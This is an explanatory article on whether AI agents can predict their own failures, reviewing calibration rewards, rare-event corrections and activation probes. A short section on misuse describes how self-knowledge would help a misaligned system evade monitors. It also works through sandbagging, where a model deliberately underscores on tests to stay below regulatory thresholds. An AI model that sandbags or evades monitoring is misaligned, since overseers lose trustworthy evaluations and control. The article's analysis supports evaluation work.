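Failure was common in both main studies. Half of the contracts were unsolvable, and the agents on SWE-bench Pro failed between 65% and 78% of their tasks. Overconfidence as large as the researchers found is possible only when failures are common. A system that succeeds 99% of the time can't overstate its average success rate by more than one percentage point, even if it claims to be certain of every success. The main finding of both studies therefore does little to predict how such a system would do. The important ability for that system is picking out the few tasks it will fail, and no model in either study was good at that.

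Learning from results would also be much slower if only 1% of contracts were unsolvable. A model would then have a 92% chance of reaching its ninth contract without a failure, and it would have to accept about 400 contracts to see as many failures as the models in the experiment saw in eight. A one-line summary could cover all 400 results, but if it showed 99% accuracy and 99% average confidence, the model would have no gap between the two to correct.

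The later version of Fang and colleagues' work includes one test nearer to these conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 96% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. With the game summary and step-by-step reasoning, its ECE fell from 0.022 to 0.011, while its AUROC went from 0.68 to 0.63, well within the variation between runs. The method corrected a small error in the model's average confidence, but there was no sign that it helped the model recognise its mistakes.

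The usefulness of a forecast also depends on how rare failures are. In their earlier post, Barkan and colleagues varied the share of solvable contracts and found that forecasts improved on chance only in a middle range. When nearly every contract was solvable, forecasts did not improve a model's results, even with the best cut-off. This is partly because a failure lost as much as a success gained. If a success gains r and a failure loses c, a contract is worth accepting when its chance of success exceeds c/(r + c). With equal stakes the threshold is 50%, so a system should decline only tasks it is more likely to fail than complete. It should therefore accept a group of schema changes with an 80% success rate, even if it almost never fails at other tasks. But if a failure lost more than four times what a success gained, the system should decline the whole group, so knowing about the group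 would be valuable.

### Misuse and misalignment

An accurate self-model would be just as useful to an AI system working against its overseers. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent directed to carry out a cyberattack. A single failed action can get the agent caught, so it is more dangerous if it knows in advance which actions will fail. The same is true of a misaligned system looking for a chance to evade its monitors. On this view, the overconfidence of current models limits some risks, and developers could increase those risks by training models to be less overconfident.

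Self-knowledge also affects sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test, perhaps to stay under a regulatory threshold. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but gives itself a 90% chance on each, and it wants a score of 45. It will try to answer about half the questions correctly and deliberately get the rest wrong. It will then score about 30, low enough to arouse suspicion. When Barkan and colleagues simulated models aiming for GPT-4.1's score on BigCodeBench, all of them scored below the weakest model in the study. The error disappears as a model's true success rate approaches 100%, because high confidence is then accurate. Evaluators who hope to catch sandbagging this way therefore need to include tasks the model can't do.

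## Training an agent to predict its own failures

In the previous experiments, models could learn from their failures only through the text in their prompts. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights. The model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends partly on how closely the model's stated confidence matches the result, the model should learn to state accurate probabilities. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent this way on tasks that take many steps, extending an earlier method for single answers.

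### RLCR, a reward for single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Reasoning models usually earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess pays as well as a sound answer and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Under RLCR, the model states a confidence q after its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier score:

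reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward made of the Brier score alone would have a loophole, because a model could give an answer that it knew was wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The extra y closes the loophole. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

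With the Brier score, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 from an honest attempt, compared with 0 from a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that even the Brier version gives right and wrong answers the same reward, 0, when the stated confidence is 0%, so the paper tests a reward with a guaranteed gap between them.

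Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. On the standard test questions, the model trained with the usual reward got 37% wrong and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The model trained with RLCR got 38% wrong, but its ECE was 0.03 and its AUROC 0.69. On mathematics, where both versions got about 27% wrong, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. A separate classifier trained to judge the finished mathematics answers had a higher AUROC, 0.78. On six unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model trained on the multi-paragraph questions had an ECE of 0.21, about half that of the usual method but still large.

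These are after-the-fact confidences for single answers, which would come too late to stop a long task that is going wrong.

### Scoring each step against the final outcome

Hathidara trained a version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step the agent chose an action from a list, then stated as a whole number from 0 to 100 its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The target for the confidence c at step t is

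c ≈ P(Y = 1 | history up to step t)

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Every step in an attempt therefore has the same label. Hathidara's reason for not judging each action separately is that long tasks have many valid routes, which leaves the correctness of a single step poorly defined.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Hathidara used groups of six. Each step receives a score called the advantage:

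advantage = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄)

Ȳ is the group's success rate, r is the reward for that step's confidence and r̄ is the group's average of r. A positive advantage makes the step's action and stated confidence more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the basic version, the confidence reward is

r = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.10 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

The first part is the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. The second is the spread term, which is largest at 50% and is meant to stop the agent from always answering 0% or 100%. The last adds a small bonus when the agent writes its confidence in the required format (e = 1).

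Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. Ȳ is then one third, so every step of a successful attempt gets +0.67 from the first bracket and every step of a failed attempt gets −0.33. If the agent states 90% confidence at some step of a failed attempt, the Brier part of the reward is 0.19, compared with 0.96 if it states 20%. GRPO already requires these attempts, so collecting the outcomes takes no extra runs.

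In the online runs, the agent learned from 2,880 fresh attempts of its own, made over 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts at each task. The tasks came from a pool of 45 that the untrained agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. For the offline runs, Hathidara recorded one attempt per game by the untrained agent and cut the recordings into steps. The model generated eight replies to each step, and the program scored all eight against the recorded outcome. In offline training the agent never sees the results of its own actions, but a run took about ten minutes on one processor, compared with eight hours online.

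### What the agent learned

Offline training raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (simulated online shopping). The 0.85 figure is based on about 20 successful steps. Successful attempts were rare in these recordings, and the 10% of steps with the highest stated confidence belonged to them about 4.3 times as often as the average step did.

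Negative token entropy in the untrained model, which measures how sure the model is of each word it writes, did nearly as well. Its AUROCs were 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81 in the same three environments, and it beat the trained confidence in ALFWorld.

In the online setting, Hathidara compared agents trained with four versions of the confidence reward to the untrained agent and to an agent rewarded only for task success and correct format. Two versions use a "balanced" Brier score, which gives successes and failures equal weight. Two replace the spread term with a dispersion term, which rewards confidence for differing from the group's average.

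| Confidence reward | AUROC, first three steps | ECE, all steps | Mean confidence, all steps | Mean confidence, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.69 | 0.419 | 48% | 48% |
| Format only | 0.71 | 0.429 | 47% | 48% |
| Brier + spread | 0.76 | 0.115 | 16% | 19% |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 0.77 | 0.114 | 16% | 18% |
| Brier + dispersion | 0.79 | 0.054 | 9% | 11% |
| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 0.74 | 0.053 | 8% | 10% |

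All the agents failed about 80% of their attempts, so training for calibration did not reduce task success. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between the four mean little.

Most of the fall in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 comes from learning the base rate. Failed attempts ran about four times as long as successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to a success. An agent that stated 5% or 6% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents learned a little more than the base rate, and their Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belonged to successes, they scored between 0.137 and 0.157, while a constant forecast would score about 0.16.

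#### The depth-only baseline

Attempt length also distorts the AUROC. Late steps belong almost entirely to failures, so a rule that ranks steps only by how early they come has an AUROC of 0.82 on the untrained agent's steps, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence. After training, the confidence reached at most 0.80 over all steps, and the rule still matched or beat it in every version. Hathidara therefore relies on the first three steps, where the rule's AUROC falls to 0.50 and any improvement must come from something other than position.

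#### Tasks and attempts

An agent can get a good AUROC in the first three steps by recognising hard tasks, or by recognising when a particular attempt has started badly. To separate these two abilities, Hathidara computed one AUROC using each task's average confidence and another by comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task.

The gain was in recognising tasks, with the between-task AUROC rising from 0.83 to 0.85–0.90, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. The within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 afterwards. It fell slightly in all four versions on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, but there were only 7 to 13 such tasks and none of the changes was significant. Hathidara had chosen the within-task measure in advance as the test of success, and no version passed.

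Training also helped the agent predict its failures earlier. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check on 64 tasks, with no randomness in its choice of words, the untrained agent always stated 50% confidence at the first step. By the third step, however, it ranked tasks fairly well. If an overseer let each agent finish only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, the success rate would be about 36% with the untrained agent and no higher with the trained ones. Training mainly provides a usable forecast a few steps earlier, which matters most when the first steps use a lot of resources or are hard to undo.

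In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. But an agent rewarded only for task success and format did about as well over those three steps, so the confidence reward may not have caused the rise. The TextWorld agents failed between 74% and 85% of their attempts.

### The spread term

None of these experiments involved an agent that rarely fails. The published reward formula nevertheless determines which confidence would earn the most at any success rate, and the following calculations derive it. Suppose the true success probability is p. The expected reward from the Brier part and the spread term, leaving out constants, is

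−(c − p)² + 0.4c(1 − c)

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(c − p) + 0.4(1 − 2c) = 0, and so

c = (2p + 0.4)/2.8

The agent maximizes its reward by stating 50% when its true success probability is 50%, 85% when it is 99%, and 86% when success is certain. In the running example from the first section, it would state about 71% for the 40 schema changes and 86% for the other 960 tasks. The AUROC is still 0.88, but the ECE rises from almost zero to 0.14.

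An overseer could reverse the distortion with p = 1.4c − 0.2 if training had brought the agent to the optimum. The measured results only partly match this formula. Over all steps, about 5% of which belonged to successes, it predicts a mean confidence of 18%, and Hathidara measured 16% for the plain Brier version. Over the first three steps, it predicts 28%, but the measured mean was 19%, almost the same as the actual success rate. The agent may not have learned to separate early steps from late ones, in which case reversing the distortion at every step would make its early forecasts worse.

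The term can also make the ranking less accurate. In offline WebShop runs with a reward for ordering steps correctly, raising the term's weight from 0 to 0.10 lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.68. For an agent that usually succeeds, the simplest remedy is to drop the term. The agent would also need a finer scale than whole percentages, which can't express a failure rate between 0 and 1%.

### Giving successes and failures equal weight

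The balanced Brier score is meant to keep the more common outcome from dominating. In a group with success rate Ȳ, it multiplies the score of each success by 0.5/Ȳ and the score of each failure by 0.5/(1 − Ȳ). If five of six attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 0.6 and the failure has a weight of 3, so the successes together weigh as much as the failure. If the agent gives the same forecast for all six attempts, the best forecast is therefore 50%, although the success rate is 83%.

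When all six attempts succeed, there is no failure to balance and the best forecast is 100%. Averaging over many groups, and leaving the spread term aside, the published weights make the best forecast

c = A/(A + B)

where A = 1 − (1 − p)⁶ is the chance that a group contains a success and B = 1 − p⁶ is the chance that it contains a failure. At a true success probability of 99%, B is 5.9% and the agent should state 94%. At 80% it should state 58%. When failures are rare, the weights exaggerate the chance of failure by a factor of almost six, the size of the group.

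This shift didn't appear in Hathidara's measurements. By the same derivation with the spread term included, the best stated probability is 22% even for a task the agent never completes, but the measured mean was 16%. Either the agent had not reached the optimum or the program handled one-sided groups differently from the formula.

A result from a setting with fewer failures suggests that reweighting also does little to improve discrimination. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trained a model to break its answers into factual claims and state a confidence for each. As training reduced the share of false claims to about 16%, the model came to state confidences above 0.9 for about 95% of its claims. Giving extra weight to the rarer false claims lowered the ECE from 0.154 to 0.143 but left the AUROC at 0.62.

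Liu and Wang got better results with pairs of responses that made the same claims with different confidences, where the confidences in one response had been corrected to fit the evidence. Training the model to prefer the corrected response raised the AUROC to 0.65, and further training on accuracy raised it to 0.67. They argue that GRPO provides little information about confidence because it compares whole responses, whose rewards differ mostly because their claims differ in accuracy.

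### Oversampling failures and restoring the true odds

A developer can also keep every failure in the training data but only a sample of the successes. Political scientists who study war also work with rare events. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them at war. They show that researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases with little loss of information. Collecting more than about two to five peaceful cases per war is seldom worthwhile.

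A model trained on the reduced data will overstate the rare event, but the correction is simple. For a logistic regression it changes only the constant term. Written in terms of odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success), it is

true odds = predicted odds × [τ/(1 − τ)] × [(1 − s)/s]

where τ is the true failure rate and s is the share of failures in the training data. The odds form follows from Bayes' theorem, so it also works for a language model that is calibrated on the balanced data.

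If half the training examples are failures but the true failure rate is 1%, the correction multiplies the predicted odds of failure by 1/99. A predicted failure chance of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 9/99, or about 0.091. The corrected chance is 0.091/1.091, or about 8%. A predicted 50% becomes 1%, and a predicted 99% becomes 50%.

King and Zeng also give a version that reweights the data during training. Here each failure would have a weight of 0.02 and each success 1.98, the reverse of the weighting in the balanced Brier score.

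The correction depends on knowing τ, the true failure rate. If the developer's only evidence is 10 failures in 1,000 attempts, τ is uncertain enough that the predicted 90% could correspond to anything from 4% to 14%. The data must also be random samples of all failures and all successes. King and Zeng give an example of a bad design that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A developer who took failures from customer complaints and successes from routine logs would make the same mistake, because the model could learn which tasks customers complain about.

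Oversampling doesn't add information about failure either, because copying ten failures fifty times still leaves only ten distinct failures. Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples. A rough formula that King and Zeng derive for a simple case puts the shortfall at about 5% of the estimated rate with 10 failures in 1,000 attempts, and 22% with 2 failures in 200.

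Hathidara rebalanced the offline WebShop data in the other direction, raising the share of successes from 7.2% to 35%. Under the correction, a predicted 50% chance of success on those data would mean about 13% in ordinary use. The correction doesn't change Hathidara's reported AUROCs.

Selecting harder tasks, unlike selecting failed attempts, needs no correction in principle, because it leaves the chance of success on each problem unchanged. For their mathematics training, Damani and colleagues kept only problems that another model, Llama 8B, solved at most 70% of the time. But the model must then apply what it learned on hard problems to the easier ones that make up most of its work, and their experiment on unfamiliar datasets shows how much calibration can worsen in such a transfer.

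### When every attempt succeeds

If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, 94% of its groups of six attempts will contain no failure. In those groups, Y − Ȳ is zero for every attempt, so it provides no information about which actions were better. If the stated confidences vary, however, the higher ones still receive more reward because every attempt succeeded, and training raises the agent's confidence towards 100%.

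This effect was useful in Hathidara's experiments, where one-sided groups were often groups of failures and so lowered the agent's confidence on tasks that it always failed. Hathidara credits these failure groups with teaching the agent to recognise such tasks at the first step. But for an agent that nearly always succeeds, one-sided groups raise confidence on almost every task, and only the occasional failure lowers it.

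With the plain Brier reward, successes push the agent's stated confidence c up, failures push it down, and the two balance when c equals the true success rate. The slope of the reward determines how strongly an outcome moves c, and its size is 2(1 − c) for a success and 2c for a failure. At a stated confidence of 99%, the slope is 0.02 for a success and 1.98 for a failure, so 99 successes exactly offset one failure. The stated confidence is accurate on average, but it depends on rare, large corrections and will drift upwards between them.

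Standard GRPO upsets this balance because it divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. When the forecasts in a group are close together and share the same outcome, that standard deviation is proportional to the slope. Dividing by it makes each success count about as much as each failure. Ninety-nine successes then far outweigh one failure, and the forecast rises to the top of the scale.

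In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this pattern in experiments. With the division, a small artificial forecaster trained on events with known probabilities learned to state the highest available probability for anything more likely than not and the lowest for everything else. Its ECE was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it. A language model that predicted the results of gene experiments, on data with equal numbers of positive and negative results, had an ECE of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves a more general result for forecasts over several outcomes, where the division can also make a forecast too cautious. Damani and colleagues left the division out, and it doesn't appear in Hathidara's formula for online training.

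Learning can also stop altogether. If all six attempts state 100% at the first step and one fails, the five successes together raise the probability of stating 100% by exactly as much as the failure lowers it. No attempt stated 80%, so the training doesn't reinforce that answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such training learns only from confidence values the model already produces. An agent that states the same confidence for every task can therefore keep doing so despite its failures.

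A direct loss on the stated confidence avoids the problem. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a loss that compares the model's numerical confidence with the correct label. This loss has a nonzero gradient even when every attempt states the same number, so a single failure lowers the stated confidence without comparing attempts within the group.

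The number of failures still limits what the agent can learn. In 2,880 attempts, as many as in Hathidara's online training, an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail about 29 times. If the failures were distributed as in the running example, about 23 would occur among some 115 schema changes, which is probably enough to teach the agent that schema changes are riskier. The other six would be scattered over more than 2,700 attempts, too few to show what they had in common.

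## Predicting failure from other models' records, internal activations and action logs

Six scattered failures are too few to show what makes a task hard for an agent, but other systems have probably failed at similar tasks hundreds of times. A developer can train a predictor on those systems' records, and can also look for warning signs in the agent's own activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes) or in the log of a whole run. Either kind of predictor runs alongside the agent and supplies success probabilities for its self-model, so the agent doesn't have to state them itself.

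### One predictor for eight models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict whether each of eight models had answered exam questions correctly. The predictor's prompt contains the exam question, the name of the model that answered it, the full text of the answer and a question about whether the answer is right. The predictor's estimate is the probability it gives to the word "yes". Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the recorded results.

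The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. There were about 10,000 graded answers for each of the eight models, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Failures were common. Three of the largest models got between 16% and 22% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 1,600 to 2,200 failures each.

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained eight specialised predictors, each on one model's record, starting from the same model as the general predictor, Qwen3-8B. On about 3,500 new questions, the general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the specialised ones, and did better for all eight models. Both kinds were well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.024 and 0.026.

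Some of this advantage came from longer training, because the general predictor trained on eight records while each specialised predictor trained on one. When both kinds trained until they stopped improving, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

The researchers also varied how much the predictors could see. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Information given to the predictor | Specialised | General |
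|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Only the first row is a forecast made in advance. The rise in the second row comes largely from the predictor's own knowledge of the subject, which lets it recognise a wrong option. The predictor would lose this advantage with a system that knows much more than it does. Removing the answering model's name lowered the general predictor's AUROC in the second row only to 0.847, so most of what it learned applies to language models in general.

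Xiao and colleagues then used the predictions to decide which questions Llama 3 70B should answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With risk held at 5%, the general predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than the model's own confidence and 10.8% more than a specialised predictor. A system that fails 1% of the time already meets a 5% limit when it answers everything, so its overseer would need a stricter limit. In the running example, declining the 40 schema changes cuts risk from 1% to 0.2% and leaves coverage at 96%.

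### When an update makes the record out of date

When a developer updates a model, failure data becomes scarce again, because the new version may complete tasks that the old one failed and fail tasks that the old one completed. A self-model that keeps the old record describes a system no longer in use, but if the developer discards that record, it will take 300 attempts without a failure just to bound the new failure rate at 1%.

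A general predictor can avoid this problem because it treats the old version as one model among many and applies what they have in common to the new one. Xiao and colleagues tested their predictor on two models whose records were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on about 10,000 of that model's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two predictors were nearly equal, at 0.877 and 0.876, although the general one was slightly less well calibrated. A developer could therefore have had a usable forecast for either model before grading any of its answers. Qwen3-32B is a larger model from the same family as one in the training set, but neither test model was an update of a training model. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when an update changes the kinds of task that a model fails.

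The new version's first few failures can then correct the overall level of the forecasts. Suppose the developer updates the system in the running example, and the new version fails 5 of its first 1,000 tasks. Five failures are too few to estimate each group's rate afresh. The developer can instead assume that the update multiplied the odds of failure by the same factor k in both groups. The old odds were 0.25 for schema changes and about 0.0021 for the other tasks, so k must satisfy

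40 × 0.25k/(1 + 0.25k) + 960 × 0.0021k/(1 + 0.0021k) = 5

Using all five failures to estimate a single number, k, gives k ≈ 0.46. The new failure rates are then about 10% for schema changes and 0.1% for everything else.

The assumption can also be tested, because it implies that about four of the five failures will be schema changes. If the assumption held, only one of the five would be a schema change about once in 200 times, so that result would mean the update has probably changed which tasks fail and made the old ranking of tasks unreliable.

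A similar correction worked when Xiao and colleagues moved their predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data, or about 700 answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031. At a 1% failure rate, 700 answers would include about seven failures, which is enough to adjust the average predicted failure rate but not much else.

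Developers who can't train a predictor can put past results in a prompt instead. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge whether Gemma 3 27B's answers were correct; 21% were wrong. Adding the five most similar past questions and their results to the prompt raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the same examples. This method suits a model that changes often, because the developer can replace the stored examples with new ones.

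### Signals inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces several thousand activations for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small predictor that takes these activations as input while the model stays fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, both on more trivia and on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

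These advance signals can weaken when a model reasons at length before answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B, set to high reasoning effort, had an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76, so some of the signal remained in nonlinear form. But when predicting the model's success rate on a question, the network lost more accuracy at high effort than the linear probe did. The signal may weaken because the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

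*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) instead introduces Gnosis, a predictor that uses the activations and attention maps produced while a model writes its answer. Attention maps record how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it processes a new one. Gnosis compresses both inputs to a fixed size, however long the answer is, and combines them to estimate the probability that the answer is right. It adds about 5 million parameters to models with 1.7 to 20 billion. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate predictor for each model on mathematics and trivia, then tested it on those subjects and on MMLU-Pro, a harder academic test not used in training.

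| Model | Test | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Mathematics | 48% | 0.95 |
| | Trivia | 56% | 0.87 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 32% | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 43% | 0.85 |
| | Trivia | 28% | 0.83 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 31% | 0.75 |

A probe that read only the last word of the answer did much worse on the small Qwen model, with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. Gnosis was also nearly as accurate using only the first 40% of an answer, so an overseer could use it to stop a failing attempt early.

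The table shows that discrimination fell on the unfamiliar test. For gpt-oss-20B on MMLU-Pro, the Brier score was only 7% better than the score from predicting the model's overall success rate for every question. On mathematics, the improvement was 38%.

Gnosis also needs many failures. Its training set for each model began with about 68,000 graded answers, from two attempts at each of 14,000 mathematics problems and one attempt at each of 40,000 trivia questions. If the models erred as often on the training trivia questions as on the trivia test, those questions alone supplied about 22,000 failures for the small Qwen model and 11,000 for gpt-oss-20B. A system that fails 1% of the time would need 1.1 million attempts to produce 11,000 failures.

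### Why few parameters suit few failures

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) used far fewer labeled examples, between 165 and 500 agent runs for each of eight datasets. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses a record of the probabilities that the agent's language model gave to the words it wrote, but not the words themselves or the agent's actions. It computes 48 features from this record, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, the model's confidence in its first and last steps, and the number of steps. Logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability with the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling.

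Training fits only 49 numbers, the 48 weights and the constant. A second version penalises nonzero weights, which removes the less useful features. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, this version kept an average of about five features.

A rough calculation shows why this economy matters. Suppose a predictor has d features with the same random spread, and the average failure differs from the average success by a squared distance D. The best weights are proportional to the difference between the two averages. Successes are plentiful, so nearly all the error comes from averaging n failures. The error in each weight has a variance of 1/n, and over all the weights these variances add up to d/n. The AUROC is then about

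Φ(D/√(2(D + d/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 1.42, perfect weights would give an AUROC of 0.80. Estimated weights give the following values.

| Failures in the training data | 5 features | 48 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The last column is about the size of a linear probe on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. With ten failures, such a probe would be close to guessing, while a five-feature predictor would lose very little accuracy. The comparison favors the small predictor because it assumes that five features contain as much information as 4,096. The table also probably overstates how many failures a well-designed probe needs, because real activations overlap heavily and a penalty on large weights reduces the error.

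Zhang and colleagues found the same advantage for small predictors in practice. With 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, their method made smaller and less variable errors than neural networks with thousands of parameters that took the raw log as input. Its AUROC on the full set was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the model's average confidence in its final step. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 0.71 and 0.61. Failures must have been fairly common on SimpleQA, because the method's Brier score of 0.140 beats a constant forecast only if at least 17% of the runs failed.

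When Zhang and colleagues moved a predictor to new tasks, it sometimes kept its ranking ability but lost its calibration, as Xiao and colleagues' general predictor did. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, a predictor trained on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.644 for one trained on the exam. But its ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03, because the agent failed far more often on the exam than on MMLU-Pro. Correcting the overall level of its predictions would remove most of that error. The same correction would not restore the ranking ability lost in the move from SimpleQA to GPQA, where the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

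Zhang and colleagues also trained a predictor on seven datasets together and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a predictor trained on GAIA itself, and they present it as a possible general-purpose tool. But its Brier score was 0.245, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Although the predictor was better calibrated than the others, it would give an overseer very little help in identifying which GAIA tasks would fail.

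Pooling datasets can also make a predictor look better than it is. The AUROC was 0.84 on the seven datasets combined, higher than on any one of them. Some of that score probably comes from telling easy datasets from hard ones, which an overseer who knows the type of task can do without a predictor.

The grading would also have to improve before anyone used this method on a system that rarely fails. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to grade the agents' answers, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. With that many grading errors, correct answers marked as failures could easily outnumber real failures.

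### Do models know their own failures best?

A model has privileged self-knowledge if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to knowing that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. It also describes a case that only looks like self-knowledge. A model that had written a sentence could report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but another model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer it just as well.

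Xiao and colleagues tested whether models have this advantage in predicting their own success. They trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both their own results and each other's from the question alone. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Those figures prove little, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and a predictor that always expected success would have done as well. The AUROCs are more informative:

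| Predictor | Qwen's results | Llama's results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. Averaging across the two predictors cancels out that difference in general skill. The average is 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model, an advantage of about 0.01 for self-prediction. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.009 and 0.005. All three differences favor self-prediction, but with 3,500 test questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

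When the predictors could also read the answers, the AUROC of self-prediction was about 0.015 lower in both pairs for which AUROCs are available. A model that made an error in answering may make the same error when it judges the answer.

The success of probes is consistent with these results. A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about whether it will succeed, but much of that information may concern the question's difficulty, which another model could also judge by reading the question. Researchers also usually compare probes with the model's stated confidence. If a probe predicts success better, the activations contain information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect, but an outsider may still be able to get the same information elsewhere.

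The gap between a model's information and its statements can be large. Llama 3 70B's judgments of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.58 before any training and 0.79 after training on its own record. Some of the increase came from new information in the record, but the model evidently also had knowledge relevant to its errors that it wasn't using when it judged its answers. Training a model to state better confidences, as the reinforcement learning experiments did, can close this gap even if the model has no private knowledge.

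A stricter test would compare a probe on the model's own activations with probes on other models' activations, as *Masked by Consensus* (2026) does. Ghasemabadi and Niu provide a rough version of this comparison. They used the Gnosis predictor trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge answers from a 4-billion-parameter one. Gnosis is built to fit one model's activations, so it apparently used the small model's activations as that model processed the larger one's answers. Its AUROCs were 0.93 on mathematics, 0.86 on trivia and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a predictor with access to the larger model's own activations. If Gnosis did use the small model's activations, access to the larger model's own activations improved AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03.

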